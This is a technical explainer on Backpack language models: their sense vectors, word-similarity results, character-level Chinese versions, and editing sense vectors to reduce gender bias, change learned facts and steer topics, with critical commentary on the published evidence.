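A Backpack divides a word into sense vectors according to what the word helps to predict. Hewitt and colleagues say that these vectors do not correspond to traditional word senses, such as those in a dictionary. For example, one sense vector of "science" is mostly devoted to "settled", which is not a meaning of "science" but helps predict text about it. "Pizza" has only one common meaning but gets sixteen sense vectors, as do "the" and the comma.

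Different meanings can also share a vector. In a small Backpack that Skianis and colleagues trained, the two senses most specific to "rock" both mixed geology with music.

Chen and Kim found something closer to dictionary senses when they looked at sense vectors and weights together. They took 500 Wikipedia sentences containing "black" and 1,000 frequent words that could have replaced it. For each sense number, they calculated how much every earlier token favoured "black" over each alternative, then grouped the alternatives that had similar patterns.

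In the pattern for sense 0, "white" fell into a group with "European", "American" and "German". In the pattern for sense 1, its group included "red", "short" and "right". The model apparently used different evidence to tell "black" from "white" when the words described people than when they described colours. A person reading only the stored sense vectors of "white" would not have found this split, because the nearest neighbours for both senses were mainly "black", "Black" and "White". The distinction came from how the context weighted the senses.

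### Agreement with human similarity ratings

To test whether the sense vectors are informative across the vocabulary, which hand-picked word lists can't show, Hewitt and colleagues used four older datasets in which people had rated pairs of words. SimLex-999 has 999 pairs rated for strict similarity, so a pair like "coffee" and "cup", which are related but not similar, should get a low rating. SimVerb-3500 has 3,500 pairs of verbs rated in the same way. RG-65, with 65 pairs, and WordSim-353, with 353, served as tests of relatedness, for which "coffee" and "cup" should score high.

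To get a similarity score from the model, Hewitt and colleagues took the cosine between the two words' vectors for one sense number:

$$\mathrm{Sim}_\ell(x, x') = \cos\big(C(x)_\ell,\; C(x')_\ell\big)$$

They also tried a stricter measure, the lowest of the sixteen cosines, on the reasoning that very similar words should be alike in every respect:

$$\mathrm{Sim}_{\min}(x, x') = \min_\ell \mathrm{Sim}_\ell(x, x')$$

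The results are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. A value of 1 means the vectors rank the word pairs in the same order as people do, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Vectors compared | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | RG-65 | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack (170M), sense 12 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Backpack, sense 14 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.655 |
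| Backpack, minimum over senses | 0.540 | 0.471 | 0.653 | 0.607 |
| Transformer (124M) embeddings | 0.478 | 0.363 | 0.634 | 0.681 |
| GPT-2 (1.5B) embeddings | 0.523 | 0.418 | 0.670 | 0.706 |
| GPT-J (6B) embeddings | 0.492 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.673 |
| word2vec | 0.442 | 0.367 | 0.679 | 0.684 |
| Best specialised method, one vector per word | 0.554 | 0.473 | 0.835 | 0.764 |
| Best specialised method, several vectors per word | 0.605 | 0.528 | – | 0.807 |

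Hewitt and colleagues stress the comparison with GPT-J, a Transformer about 35 times the size of the Backpack. The Backpack's sense 12 scores higher than GPT-J's embeddings on three tests. It scores slightly lower on RG-65 (0.754 against 0.766), but that test has only 65 word pairs, so the difference means little.

The comparison with GPT-J is less impressive than the model's size suggests, because the test uses only its embeddings, which leave out nearly everything the model computes. The embeddings of the smaller GPT-2 beat GPT-J's on three of the four tests, and they score almost the same as sense 12 on SimLex-999. The fairest comparison is with the 124M Transformer, which Hewitt and colleagues trained on the same text as the Backpack. Sense 12 beats it on all four tests. Having sixteen senses to choose from gives the Backpack some advantage, but a lucky choice would not easily produce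 four clear wins at once.

The results across tests also fit the labels. Sense 14, which lists the objects of verbs, does best on the verb test, as expected if similar verbs take similar objects. The minimum does best on SimLex-999 and worst on WordSim-353, where related words can be rated highly even if they differ in many respects.

Skianis and colleagues, who had no part in the original work, ran the tests again on the released model in 2026. The minimum over senses scored 0.568 on SimLex-999, against the published 0.540, and their other scores were also 0.02 to 0.07 higher. They found the same pattern, with the minimum strongest on SimLex-999 and a single sense strongest on RG-65 and WordSim-353. They put the higher scores down to differences in which words the test covered and to choosing the best sense separately for each dataset. Only the first of these can explain the 0.568, because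 the minimum uses all sixteen senses and leaves nothing to choose. (Many test words are not single tokens. Hewitt and colleagues averaged the vectors of the pieces for the Backpack and used only the first piece for GPT-J, whichever worked better for each model.)

Skianis and colleagues also tested the smaller Backpack they had trained themselves, which has 70 million parameters. This test provides evidence about whether the results hold for another Backpack, which a rerun on the same weights can't do. The smaller model's best senses scored 0.42 on SimLex-999 and 0.70 on WordSim-353, compared with 0.37 and 0.45 for the embeddings from which it computes them. The sense network's only input is the embedding, so it can't add information about a word, but it rearranges the existing information so that cosine similarity can capture it.

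None of these tests uses a readout, because a cosine compares two sense vectors without using the output matrix. In the toy vocabulary, the sense vector (1.5, −0.5) of "bank" scores "loan" 3 and "river" −1. If we reversed the sign of every sense vector in the model, the "bank" vector would score "loan" −3 and "river" 1, and the model would predict very badly. Its results on all four tests would still be identical, because reversing every vector leaves the cosines unchanged.

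The ratings therefore support a narrower claim than the word lists do, namely that the sense vectors hold a good deal of information about how words relate and that different sense numbers hold different parts of it. They also give some reason to expect consistent readouts, because two vectors that point in the same direction rank the vocabulary identically. If the sense 14 vectors of two verbs have a cosine near 1, they will promote much the same objects. But we can't tell from the ratings whether "objects of verbs" is a good name for what sense 14 promotes, or whether its top five tokens represent the other fifty thousand well.

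### A Backpack for Chinese characters

Most of the readable examples so far have been whole words. Hewitt and colleagues warned that a Backpack might be harder to interpret in languages where tokens match words less closely than in English. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* tests this in Chinese, using one token per character. Most Chinese words have two or more characters, so nearly every token is smaller than a word.

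The Chinese Backpacks use the English design, with 16 sense vectors per character and small changes to stabilise training. Sun and Hewitt trained models of two sizes on 14.3 gigabytes of Wikipedia entries, news articles and online questions and answers. They removed one layer from each Backpack's Transformer to offset some of the extra parameters, but the Backpacks were still larger than the Transformers used for comparison. They measured perplexity and also used a test similar to LAMBADA, in which the model must fill in the last significant word of a passage of at least 150 characters.

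| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | First guess correct | Correct within three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, micro | 27M | 16.25 | 2.98% | 7.46% |
| Transformer, micro | 18M | 16.66 | 2.44% | 5.51% |
| Backpack, small | 134M | 9.18 | 4.16% | 10.60% |
| Transformer, small | 104M | 8.87 | 4.27% | 10.42% |

Sun and Hewitt describe the perplexities as similar and the accuracy as significantly improved, but the accuracy improves only for the micro models. At the larger size, the Backpack has 30 million more parameters than the Transformer, yet its perplexity is slightly worse and its accuracy about the same. In English, too, the Backpack's lead in perplexity shrank as the models grew.

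The Chinese Backpack was also harder to train. A normalisation step after the weighted sum would have kept the numbers in range but made the readout inexact. Without one, a batch of poor text could change the sense vectors drastically and derail the training. *Nano Backpack Language Model on Chinese Characters*, an earlier student report by Sun on the same project, describes three attempts at the design. The second accidentally included a normalisation step just before the logits, which broke the linearity.

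Two of the senses in the published Chinese model look much like English ones. Sense 10 promotes characters that complete a word, like sense 3 in English. Sense 12 promotes related characters, and the English sense for relatedness also happens to be number 12.

| Character | Sense 10 (translation of the completed word) | Sense 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 天 (sky, day) | 涯 (distant land), 津 (Tianjin), 竺 (ancient India), 骄 (exceptional talent), 籁 (beautiful voice) | 早 (early), 夜 (night), 醒 (wake up), 晚 (night), 凌 (approach) |
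| 进 (enter, advance) | 驻 (settle in), 入 (enter), 军 (march), 攻 (attack), 展 (make progress) | 步 (step), 必 (must), 毯 (blanket), 卧 (lie), 洄 (eddy) |

The sense 10 lists are easy to check, because each character either completes a real word or doesn't. The sense 12 label fits the list for 天 reasonably well, since most of the characters concern times of day. It hardly fits the list for 进. "Must" and "blanket" have no clear link to entering, and 步 completes the word 进步, "progress", as a sense 10 character would. In a longer version of the table, Sun and Hewitt themselves label sense 12 "relatedness or composition". The English and Chinese sense numbers match only by coincidence. In Sun's earlier model, sense 8 completed words and sense 13 held related characters.

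### How character senses combine into words

A compound's meaning often differs from that of its parts. The Chinese word for "computer", 电脑, combines the characters for "electric" and "brain". The model has no vector for the whole word, so it must make the right predictions by adding the sense vectors of the two characters.

Sun and Hewitt suggest that it does so by weighting the characters of such a word in the same proportions everywhere. For sense number $\ell$, let $A$ be the total weight on the word's characters and $\lambda_{\ell s}$ the share that goes to character $x_s$. The word then contributes

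$$A \sum_{s} \lambda_{\ell s}\, C(x_s)_\ell$$

If the shares never change, the sum always has the same direction, and context affects only its size $A$. The model would in effect have a sense vector for the whole word, and that vector would have its own exact readout.

To test this, they put 326 words into seven short sentence openings, such as "In TV, it is said that", and measured how much each character's share differed from its average. They compared ordinary compounds, loanwords that use characters only for their sound, and four-character idioms.

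| Type of word | Share varies by up to 10% | By 10–20% | By more than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds (120) | 69.5% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
| Loanwords (102) | 60.6% | 29.6% | 9.8% |
| Idioms (104) | 84.9% | 13.9% | 1.2% |

The shares are mostly stable. For 手机 ("mobile phone", from "hand" plus "machine"), all sixteen senses stay within 10%. The shares vary much more for some words, and Sun and Hewitt don't know why. For 孤独 ("lonely"), nine of the sixteen senses vary by more than 20%.

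The ranking of the three types does not fit the proposed explanation well. Weights should be most stable where the characters reveal least about the word's meaning, which would put loanwords at or near the top, but loanwords came last. Idioms came first, but if the bands are percentage points, part of that lead may arise because each of an idiom's four characters has a smaller share than a character in a two-character compound, and so has less room to vary.

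Human ratings give a further check. Sun and Hewitt represented each word by the average of its characters' sense vectors and compared the cosines with two Chinese sets of rated pairs, WordSim-240 and WordSim-297. The small Backpack's sense 9 scored 0.384 and 0.426, against 0.225 and 0.334 for the Transformer's embeddings. The micro Backpack won on the first set and lost on the second, by 0.226 to 0.271. Word2vec, trained directly on whole words, scored 0.561 and 0.626, so averaging characters loses much of what a model can learn about words. (The paper's text calls these Spearman correlations and its table calls them Pearson correlations, which compare the values instead of the ranks.)

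Sun found that plain averages of the vectors did better in the earlier models than combinations using the model's own weights, the opposite of what we would expect if those weights build word meanings. The small model scored 0.379 and 0.491 with plain averages, but 0.324 and 0.364 with the weights it gave the characters when they appeared alone. Good weights for predicting the next character are evidently not the best ones for judging similarity.

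Changing the weights by hand gave clearer results. The word for "beach", 沙滩, combines 沙 (sand) and 滩 (beach or shore). Sun and Hewitt quadrupled the weight on one character relative to the other while keeping the word's total contribution constant. With more weight on 沙, the character for "castle" became 1.42 times as likely to come next and the one for "sea" 0.62 times as likely. With more weight on 滩, "castle" became 0.70 times as likely, "sea" 1.24 times and "bask" 1.48 times. The two characters keep separate associations inside the compound, which the model normally blends.

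### Idioms and word fragments

Reading the characters one at a time can completely fail to explain a prediction. The idiom 画蛇添足, "draw a snake and add feet", means to spoil something by overdoing it. Given the first three characters, the model correctly predicted 足, "foot". Sun found that no single sense led the model to 足, and none of the readouts gave the character an unusually high or low score.

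Many small contributions can explain this. Suppose that each of the sixteen sense numbers favours 足 over a rival character by only 0.5 logits after weighting. Each one multiplies the odds of 足 by about 1.6, too little to notice in a readout, but all sixteen together multiply the odds by $e^8$, about 3,000. Lists of top characters would not reveal this combined effect, even though the readouts are exact and their scores for 足 add up to the prediction. Sun and Hewitt conclude that a sense vector's top entries may not show how it combines with others.

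Small units also mix unrelated words in one readout. In Sun's model, the word-completing sense of 沙 promotes the second characters of 沙漠 ("desert") and 沙滩 ("beach"), where 沙 means sand. It also promotes the second character of 沙俄 ("Tsarist Russia"), where 沙 stands for the sound of "tsar". All these words share the character's sixteen vectors. Sun found that 64 senses worked better than 16 in the micro model, reaching a perplexity of 15.10 rather than 17.46 halfway through training. But extra senses also helped in English, so the improvement may have little to do with characters.

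The same problem is worse for English fragments, because most Chinese characters have a meaning of their own, while a fragment such as "iesta" does not. Messi's sense 7 promotes "iesta", presumably because of his teammate Iniesta, but the fragment's own sense vectors are shared by every word that the tokenizer splits in the same way, perhaps including "siesta". The closest Chinese parallel is the loanword, whose characters only spell out a sound, and loanwords had the least stable weights.

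Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that small fragments, which are not rare, are hard to interpret even in English. In the Wikipedia text that Skianis and colleagues used, 53% of tokens were fragments, punctuation or words missing from WordNet, a large dictionary database. The missing words include function words such as "the", so fragments alone make up a smaller share. The weighted readouts of a word's pieces still add up to the word's exact contribution in a given text, but the sum applies to other texts only to the extent that the weights stay the same.

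## Editing sense vectors to change predictions

A readout implies what should happen when someone changes the vector. If a sense of "nurse" scores "she" above "he", deleting that sense should move the model towards "he", by the sense's weight times the gap between the two scores. For a single prediction, the algebra guarantees this. The sense weights come from the Transformer, which works from token embeddings and never uses the sense vectors, so an edit to a stored sense vector leaves every weight as it was. (In longer generations, the edited predictions become part of the text, and later weights can then change.)

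The algebra can be correct even if a person has misunderstood the sense. Someone who labels a sense "gender" after reading its top few words may have missed most of what it does, or the model may get most of its gender preference from somewhere else. An edit can reveal either mistake, but only if the readout guided the edit. Some editing methods choose their vectors in other ways and rely only on each vector being the same in every text, so that one change applies everywhere.

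The edit that Chen and Kim made to sense 5 of "the" is a clean case of one guided by a readout, because the word list predicted which way the choice of verb would shift. Rescaling the other senses of "the" had weaker effects, and rescaling those of the subject noun had very little. (Their scaling factors ran from −0.5 to 2. Later models allow negative sense weights too, with side effects of their own.)

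### Gender bias in profession nouns

While inspecting sense vectors, Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many profession nouns expresses a gender stereotype through pronouns. They printed some of its most extreme scores for two nouns:

| Noun | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | professional (12.21), She (11.62) | himself (−13.38), His (−13.24), his (−12.63), he (−11.39) |
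| developer | none printed | She (−15.27), herself (−15.14), her (−13.02), corruption (−12.34), she (−12.15), HR (−12.13) |

(The paper labels these numbers log-probabilities, but a log-probability can't be positive, so they must be raw scores.)

Pronoun odds suit this kind of edit, because the softmax denominator cancels when we divide one probability by another. If sense 10 of the noun has weight $\alpha$ and scores the two pronouns $s_{\text{he}}$ and $s_{\text{she}}$, removing it changes the odds exactly as follows:

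$$\frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})} \;\to\; \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})} \times e^{-\alpha\,(s_{\text{he}} - s_{\text{she}})}$$

The scores are large enough for small weights to matter. For "nurse", "She" scores 23 higher than "he", so a weight of 0.1 multiplies the odds of "She" over "he" by $e^{2.3}$, or about 10.

Hewitt and colleagues tested the edit on 40 profession nouns in 13 text openings, such as "My CEO said that". For each text, they divided the larger of the probabilities of "he" and "she" by the smaller, then averaged the ratios. A model with no preference would score 1. They tried removing sense 10 from the noun entirely, and removing a fraction of it tuned for each noun on five other openings.

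For comparison, they made a similar edit to a Transformer. They subtracted the embedding of "she" from that of "he" to get a gender direction, then removed that direction from the noun's embedding, either fully or by a tuned amount.

| Model and edit | Average ratio | Reduction reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unmodified | 7.02 | – |
| Transformer, gender direction removed | 6.72 | 5% |
| Transformer, tuned removal | 7.02 | 0% |
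| Backpack, unmodified | 4.34 | – |
| Backpack, sense 10 removed | 2.88 | 44% |
| Backpack, tuned removal | 2.16 | 65% |

The percentages are shares of the ratio's excess over 1. The unmodified Backpack's ratio is 3.34 above the unbiased value of 1, and removing sense 10 cuts that excess by 1.46, or 44%. Measured against the whole ratio, the two Backpack edits reduce it by 34% and 50%.

Removing sense 10 clearly reduces the bias, which confirms what the readout showed about that sense. But the bias ratio is still 2.88 when the noun's sense 10 is removed entirely. The remaining bias must come from the noun's other senses or from other words in the text, whose weights can depend on the noun, as the weight on "the" does in verb agreement. Tuned removal presumably works better than full removal because removing the whole sense overcorrects for some nouns.

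The comparison with the Transformer is less informative. An embedding passes through twelve layers before it affects the logits, so there was little reason to expect removing one direction from it to work. The result shows that a sense vector is a better place to edit than an input embedding, but other edits to the Transformer might have done better. The Backpack was also less biased before any editing, and Hewitt and colleagues have no strong hypothesis for why.

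The test is also narrow, because each text has one profession and no other clue to gender, and the tuning used the same 40 nouns as the test. An average of ratios also depends heavily on extreme cases. For example, nine texts with a ratio of 1 and one with a ratio of 40 average 4.9. The only other change Hewitt and colleagues measured was a slight rise in "they" relative to "he" and "she". Mathematically, deleting sense 10 of "nurse" must also remove that sense's support for "professional".

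*Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* reports a similar result in Chinese, where editing particular senses of particular characters reduced a gender bias.

### Replacing Apple with HP in "MacBook"

Hewitt and colleagues also tried to change a fact the model had learned. They edited the sense vectors of "MacBook" so that the model would predict "HP" wherever those vectors would have led it to predict "Apple".

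Let $c$ be one sense vector of "MacBook", $r$ the output vector of "Apple" (the word to remove) and $a$ the output vector of "HP" (the word to add). The sense gives "Apple" a score of $s = c \cdot r$. To erase that score, subtract the part of $c$ that lies along $r$:

$$c - \frac{s}{\|r\|^2}\, r$$

Taking the dot product with $r$ gives $s - s = 0$, so the sense no longer favours or disfavours "Apple". Mathematicians call this a projection onto the nullspace of $r$. The edit then adds a multiple of $a$, chosen so that this new part scores $s$ for "HP":

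$$\tilde{c} = c - \frac{s}{\|r\|^2}\, r + \frac{s}{\|a\|^2}\, a$$

The dot product of the last term with $a$ is $s$, the score that "Apple" had. The same formula applies to all sixteen senses, and it leaves a sense unchanged if "Apple" had a score of zero there.

In the toy vocabulary, the first sense of "bank", (1.5, −0.5), gives "loan" a score of 3 and "river" a score of −1. Replacing "loan" with "river" changes the vector to (0, 1), which lowers the score of "loan" to 0. The score of "river" rises by the same 3 points, from −1 to 2.

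The swap is this neat only because the output vectors of "loan" and "river" are perpendicular. Those of "Apple" and "HP" probably overlap, since both words name computer makers. If the vectors had equal lengths and a cosine of 0.3, "Apple" would keep 30% of its old score and "HP" would gain only 70% of it. The edit also lowers the score of any word whose output vector resembles that of "Apple" and raises the score of any word whose output vector resembles that of "HP". Chen and Kim likewise expect an edit to "MacBook" to affect other words that the model predicts from the same evidence.

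The formula printed in the preprint doesn't quite perform this projection, because it divides by the squared length of a sense vector of "Apple" instead of $\|r\|^2$, the squared length of the word's output vector. If the sense vector were twice as long as the output vector, the formula would move only a quarter of the score. The paper describes the step as a projection onto the nullspace, so the printed denominator is probably a typo.

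Hewitt and colleagues call the experiment a qualitative proof of concept and support it with three sample texts. In one, the edited model follows a remark about the MacBook's form factor with HP's "Linux-based computing strategy" and an invented product, the "Hyper 212". In another, HP releases "a 15-year flood" of laptops. The third comes from a different edit, which associated the American football player Tom Brady with the Colts instead of the Patriots. The samples show that the new association can appear in fluent text, but not how often it does or whether the model still predicts other facts about the MacBook correctly.

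The edit also works in only one direction. It changes which words "MacBook" makes more likely but not the sense vectors of "Apple", so mentioning Apple in a text still raises the probability of "MacBook" as much as before. A person who changed their mind about who makes the MacBook would change both associations.

### Steering text towards a topic

Each of these edits changes the sense vectors of one word. Hewitt and colleagues also used readouts to choose among all 804,112 sense vectors in order to steer generated text towards a topic such as "arts & culture".

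They scored each sense by adding up its readout scores for the topic words ("arts" and "culture") and dividing by the highest score in its readout. They then ranked the senses by this score and increased the weights of the higher-ranked ones. The strongest setting multiplied the weights of the top 20% by 3.3 and the next 20% by 3, and left the rest unchanged. As the text begins to include words that a sense promotes, that sense's multiplier falls back towards 1, so that the model doesn't keep repeating the topic.

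They compared this method with Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), a considerably slower method that steers a Transformer by calculating gradients during generation. For each of 17 topics, they generated 500 texts per setting, and a separate classifier judged whether each text was on topic. They measured quality with MAUVE, which compares generated texts with human-written ones and scores a perfect match as 1.

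| Model and setting | On topic | Frequency of the topic words | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unmodified | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.95 |
| PPLM, step size 0.04 | 23.9% | 2.6% | 0.81 |
| PPLM, step size 0.06 | 37.7% | 12.3% | 0.41 |
| PPLM, step size 0.07 | 40.8% | 18.8% | 0.25 |
| Backpack, unmodified | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.92 |
| Backpack, strength 1 | 12.1% | 0.2% | 0.91 |
| Backpack, strength 2 | 24.3% | 1.5% | 0.90 |
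| Backpack, strength 3 | 35.3% | 3.5% | 0.83 |

When about 24% of each method's texts are on topic, the Backpack scores 0.90 for quality and PPLM scores 0.81, and the gap widens with stronger steering. PPLM can get a larger share of its texts on topic, but at its maximum they barely resemble human writing. At the Backpack's strongest setting, nearly two thirds of its texts miss the topic. The Backpack relies less than PPLM on repeating the topic words, which suggests that the senses it strengthens also promote related words.

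This result is limited evidence for the readouts, because the method strengthens 40% of all the sense vectors in the vocabulary, and far fewer than 40% can be about music or cookery. The ranking evidently contains useful information, since the texts move towards the topic, but the result is little evidence about the accuracy of any single list.

Chen and Kim noticed that larger weights make the summed vector longer, which makes the probabilities more extreme. With very large factors, the model would put all its probability on one token. To correct this, they divided the sum by a number that reflects the average size of the factors. This divides every logit by the same amount, which spreads out the probabilities without changing which tokens rank highest at a given point in a text. The share of texts on topic rose to 42.8% at the strongest setting, while the frequency of the topic words rose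 from 3.5% to 4.8%. They had no MAUVE scores, so the effect on text quality is unknown. They also report using 21 topic categories, not 17, which makes the comparison with the earlier figures less certain.

### Learning an edit from one example

A person found sense 10 by reading word lists. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) automated this search in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*. A canonical example is one simple statement of what the model should or should not predict, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". The model is trained on this statement, then tested on whether its predictions improve in more complicated texts, such as a paragraph about Mauritius that leads up to the capital's name.

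To limit side effects, they allowed the edited model's loss on general text (its average prediction error, from which perplexity is calculated) to rise by at most one part in 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000, depending on the experiment.

Their method, sense finetuning, trains only about ten sense vectors per example and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It chooses them by weight. For each sense vector $c$, it adds up the weights $\alpha_{tc}$ that the sense receives while the model predicts the tokens of the answer, and subtracts a multiple of $\bar{\alpha}_c$, the total weight the sense typically receives in general text:

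$$\text{importance}(c) = \sum_t \alpha_{tc} - \lambda\, \bar{\alpha}_c$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method avoids senses that the model uses everywhere. The formula doesn't use any readout, so a sense can qualify regardless of which words it promotes.

The readout comes back during training. When the aim is to make a token $y$ more likely, each training step changes a selected sense vector by

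$$\Delta c = \eta\, \alpha_c \Big( e_y - \sum_w p_w\, e_w \Big)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, $e_w$ is the output vector of token $w$, and $p_w$ is the probability the model currently gives it. The sense vector moves towards the output vector of the right answer and away from the average of the model's current predictions. Word2vec's vectors learn by almost the same rule. Because every step adds output vectors, a person can read afterwards what the sense has learned.

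For "The capital of Nauru is Yaren", the method selected senses of "aur", a fragment of "Nauru", and training raised their scores for "Y" and "aren", the two pieces of "Yaren". The altered sense vectors also apply to any other word whose tokens include "aur", so only the sense weights can stop the model from predicting "Yaren" in unrelated texts.

Hewitt and colleagues compared sense finetuning with two standard methods on the 170-million-parameter Backpack. Full finetuning adjusts all the model's parameters, and LoRA adds small trainable changes to selected matrices. All three also had a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. The tasks had different standards for success. For a capital, the model had to give the right answer at least 20% probability, and for gender, the probabilities of "he" and "she" had to be within a factor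 of 1.5 of each other. Under the strictest limit on side effects, the success rates changed as follows:

| Task | Success before editing | Full finetuning | LoRA | Sense finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding stereotypes | 76.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.9 |
| Capitals of countries | 9.9% | +2.0 | +1.7 | +2.6 |
| Chief executives of companies | 3.1% | +0.2 | −0.2 | +1.6 |
| Balanced pronouns for professions | 9.2% | −0.5 | −0.8 | +12.0 |
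| Agreement of rare verbs | 56.4% | 0.0 | 0.0 | +10.6 |
| Recent people and events | 23.0% | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Average | 29.6% | +0.3 | +0.1 | +4.8 |

Sense finetuning does clearly better on average, but more than three quarters of its gain comes from pronouns and verb agreement. In both tasks, the model chooses between two known forms, so a shift in a few scores can be enough. Learning a fact is harder, and the gains there are at most 2.6 points. With the loosest limit, sense finetuning averaged 8.6 points and full finetuning 5.7, though full finetuning did slightly better there on executives, verbs and recent events.

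The pronoun test used more varied sentences than the 2023 gender edit. On these sentences, the same Backpack produced balanced pronouns only 9.2% of the time before sense finetuning, and still only about 21% of the time afterward.

Hewitt and colleagues checked for overgeneralisation with texts in which the edit should not apply, such as a paragraph that mentions one of the countries but leads up to a city other than its capital. On these texts, sense finetuning did more damage than the other methods under the two looser limits, and almost none under the strictest. Because the edit changes the sense vector in every text, it also affects predictions where it should not, unless the weights on that vector prevent it. The weights did prevent this in one pronoun case, where the model could still copy a pronoun that had already appeared in the text after the edit to "sheriff".

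### Carrying an edit over to a larger model

GPT-J has no sense vectors, but Hewitt and colleagues found a way to give it the benefit of an edit. They ran the Backpack before and after finetuning, took the difference between the two sets of log-probabilities, and added a multiple $\beta$ of it to the log-probabilities of GPT-J. This works because both models use the same tokens. (Cruz and Aji took another route and gave a trained Transformer sense vectors of its own.)

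The Backpack's design makes the added part readable. Finetuning leaves the sense weights alone, so the two versions differ only through the changes $\Delta c$ to the selected vectors. For any token $w$, the combined model therefore gives

$$\log p_{\text{new}}(w) = \log p_{\text{GPT-J}}(w) + \beta \sum_c \alpha_c\, (e_w \cdot \Delta c) + \text{constant}$$

where the constant is the same for every token. The term in brackets is the score of $w$ in the readout of the change. GPT-J stays as opaque as before, but anyone can list exactly which words the edit promotes in it. Unchanged weights also save computation, since the Transformer inside the Backpack has to run only once for both versions.

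Under the strictest limit, this raised GPT-J's average success rate by 4.1 points, while LoRA applied to GPT-J gained 1.0 and full finetuning gained nothing. The advantage disappeared under the looser limits. Under the middle limit, LoRA gained 6.1 points and the Backpack 5.6. Under the loosest, full finetuning gained 11.5, LoRA 10.8 and the Backpack 8.3. Borrowing edits from a small Backpack is therefore most useful when the large model can change very little.

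The comparison does not include methods designed to store facts in the weights of ordinary Transformers. Hewitt and colleagues tested one such method, MEMIT, on a different model with 6.9 billion parameters. It raised success on capitals by 2.7 points when they gave it the same plain text as the other methods, and by 21.0 points when they also marked the subject of each fact.

### Gender bias in search results

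Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, applied the idea to a model that ranks passages by how well they answer a search query, rather than predicting words. They replaced the released Backpack's output matrix with a small network that produces one relevance score, then trained the model on MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries and passages.

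Without the output matrix, the model no longer turns a sense vector into word scores. The new network also has two layers, so a sense's effect on relevance depends on the other terms in the sum. Each token's sense vectors are still fixed, but they no longer give an exact readout.

Afzali and colleagues instead chose senses by cosine similarity. For each sense number, they averaged the similarity between the vectors of opposite words, such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman". A low average means that the sense distinguishes the two genders. They multiplied the weights of the two senses with the lowest averages by a factor $\lambda$ for every token, whereas the 2023 edit applied only to the profession noun.

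A low cosine is weak evidence that a sense is about gender, because a sense that separates all words sharply would also score low. Comparing the averages with those for unrelated word pairs would have helped distinguish these cases. Afzali and colleagues do not identify the two senses, so a reader can't check whether sense 10 was one of them.

To measure bias, Afzali and colleagues followed *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?* (2020), which compared the keyword method BM25 with six neural ranking models and found considerably more bias in the neural models. The measure is how far female words such as "she" outweigh male words such as "he" in the top passages for queries that don't mention gender. They used 1,765 such queries. They measured ranking quality with MRR@10, which is higher the closer the first relevant passage in the top ten is to first place (1 is perfect).

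| Ranking model | Ranking quality (MRR@10) | Bias in the top 10, by word count | Bias in the top 10, by presence of gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.194 | 0.062 | 0.048 |
| Backpack, $\lambda = 1$ (no edit) | 0.334 | 0.064 | 0.047 |
| Backpack, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.325 | 0.053 | 0.039 |

Halving the two senses cut both bias scores by about 17% and ranking quality by less than 3%. A GPT-2 ranker of similar size had a ranking quality of 0.316, lower than even the edited Backpack's. The bias comparison doesn't include the GPT-2 ranker, so it can't establish whether the unedited Backpack is more or less biased than an ordinary Transformer.

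The measure averages signed differences, so queries whose results lean female can cancel out queries whose results lean male, and a lower score need not mean that individual rankings are more balanced. Afzali and colleagues also didn't try halving two other senses, which would show whether the choice of senses mattered. Their result is good evidence that researchers can adjust a fixed part of a Backpack with little compute after training, but they didn't test any readout.

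## Backpacks with negative sense weights

The Backpacks in the previous sections can ignore a sense but can't subtract it. Skianis and colleagues' differential Backpack can give a sense a negative weight, which lowers the logits of words at the top of the sense's readout and raises the logits of those at the bottom. The logits are still a weighted sum of readouts, so anyone who knows the weights can calculate each sense's contribution exactly.

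### How a weight becomes negative

The method comes from *Differential Transformer* (2024), which changed the attention inside ordinary Transformers. Softmax gives every token a positive weight, so the irrelevant tokens in a long text can together take up much of the total. To counter this, *Differential Transformer* computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts a multiple of one from the other, so that weight which both sets place on irrelevant tokens cancels out.

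The differential Backpack does this with its sense weights. For each sense number $\ell$, it computes two sets of weights, $p$ and $q$, each with its own queries, keys and softmax. The sense weight is

$$\alpha_{\ell ij} = p_{\ell ij} - \lambda_\ell\, q_{\ell ij}$$

where $\lambda_\ell$ is a learned number, one for each sense number. Since $p$ and $q$ each add up to one over the tokens so far, the sense weights add up to $1 - \lambda_\ell$. A single weight can be anywhere from $-\lambda_\ell$ to 1. The totals have limits too: the positive weights can't add up to more than 1, and the negative ones can't add up to more than $\lambda_\ell$ in size.

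The rest of the prediction formula stays the same. *Differential Transformer* normalises the output of each attention head after the subtraction, but Skianis and colleagues left this step out of the sense layer because it would make the readout inexact. The second set of weights adds less than 1% to the parameters and slows training by 12% to 16%.

In the toy vocabulary, the first sense of "bank" gives "river" a score of −1, "loan" 3 and "the" 1, and the second sense gives them 3, −1 and 1. Suppose, as before, that $\lambda$ is 0.5 for both sense numbers and that the other tokens contribute nothing. In a text about mortgages, the model can now give the first sense a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −0.5.

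| Token | Weights 1 and 0: logit | Probability | Weights 1 and −0.5: logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | −1 | 0.016 | −2.5 | 0.002 |
| loan | 3 | 0.87 | 3.5 | 0.95 |
| the | 1 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

With weights between 0 and 1, "river" cannot score below −1, because any positive weight on the second sense raises its score. Subtracting half of the second sense lowers it to −2.5. The subtraction also raises "loan" by 0.5, because its score in the second sense is negative.

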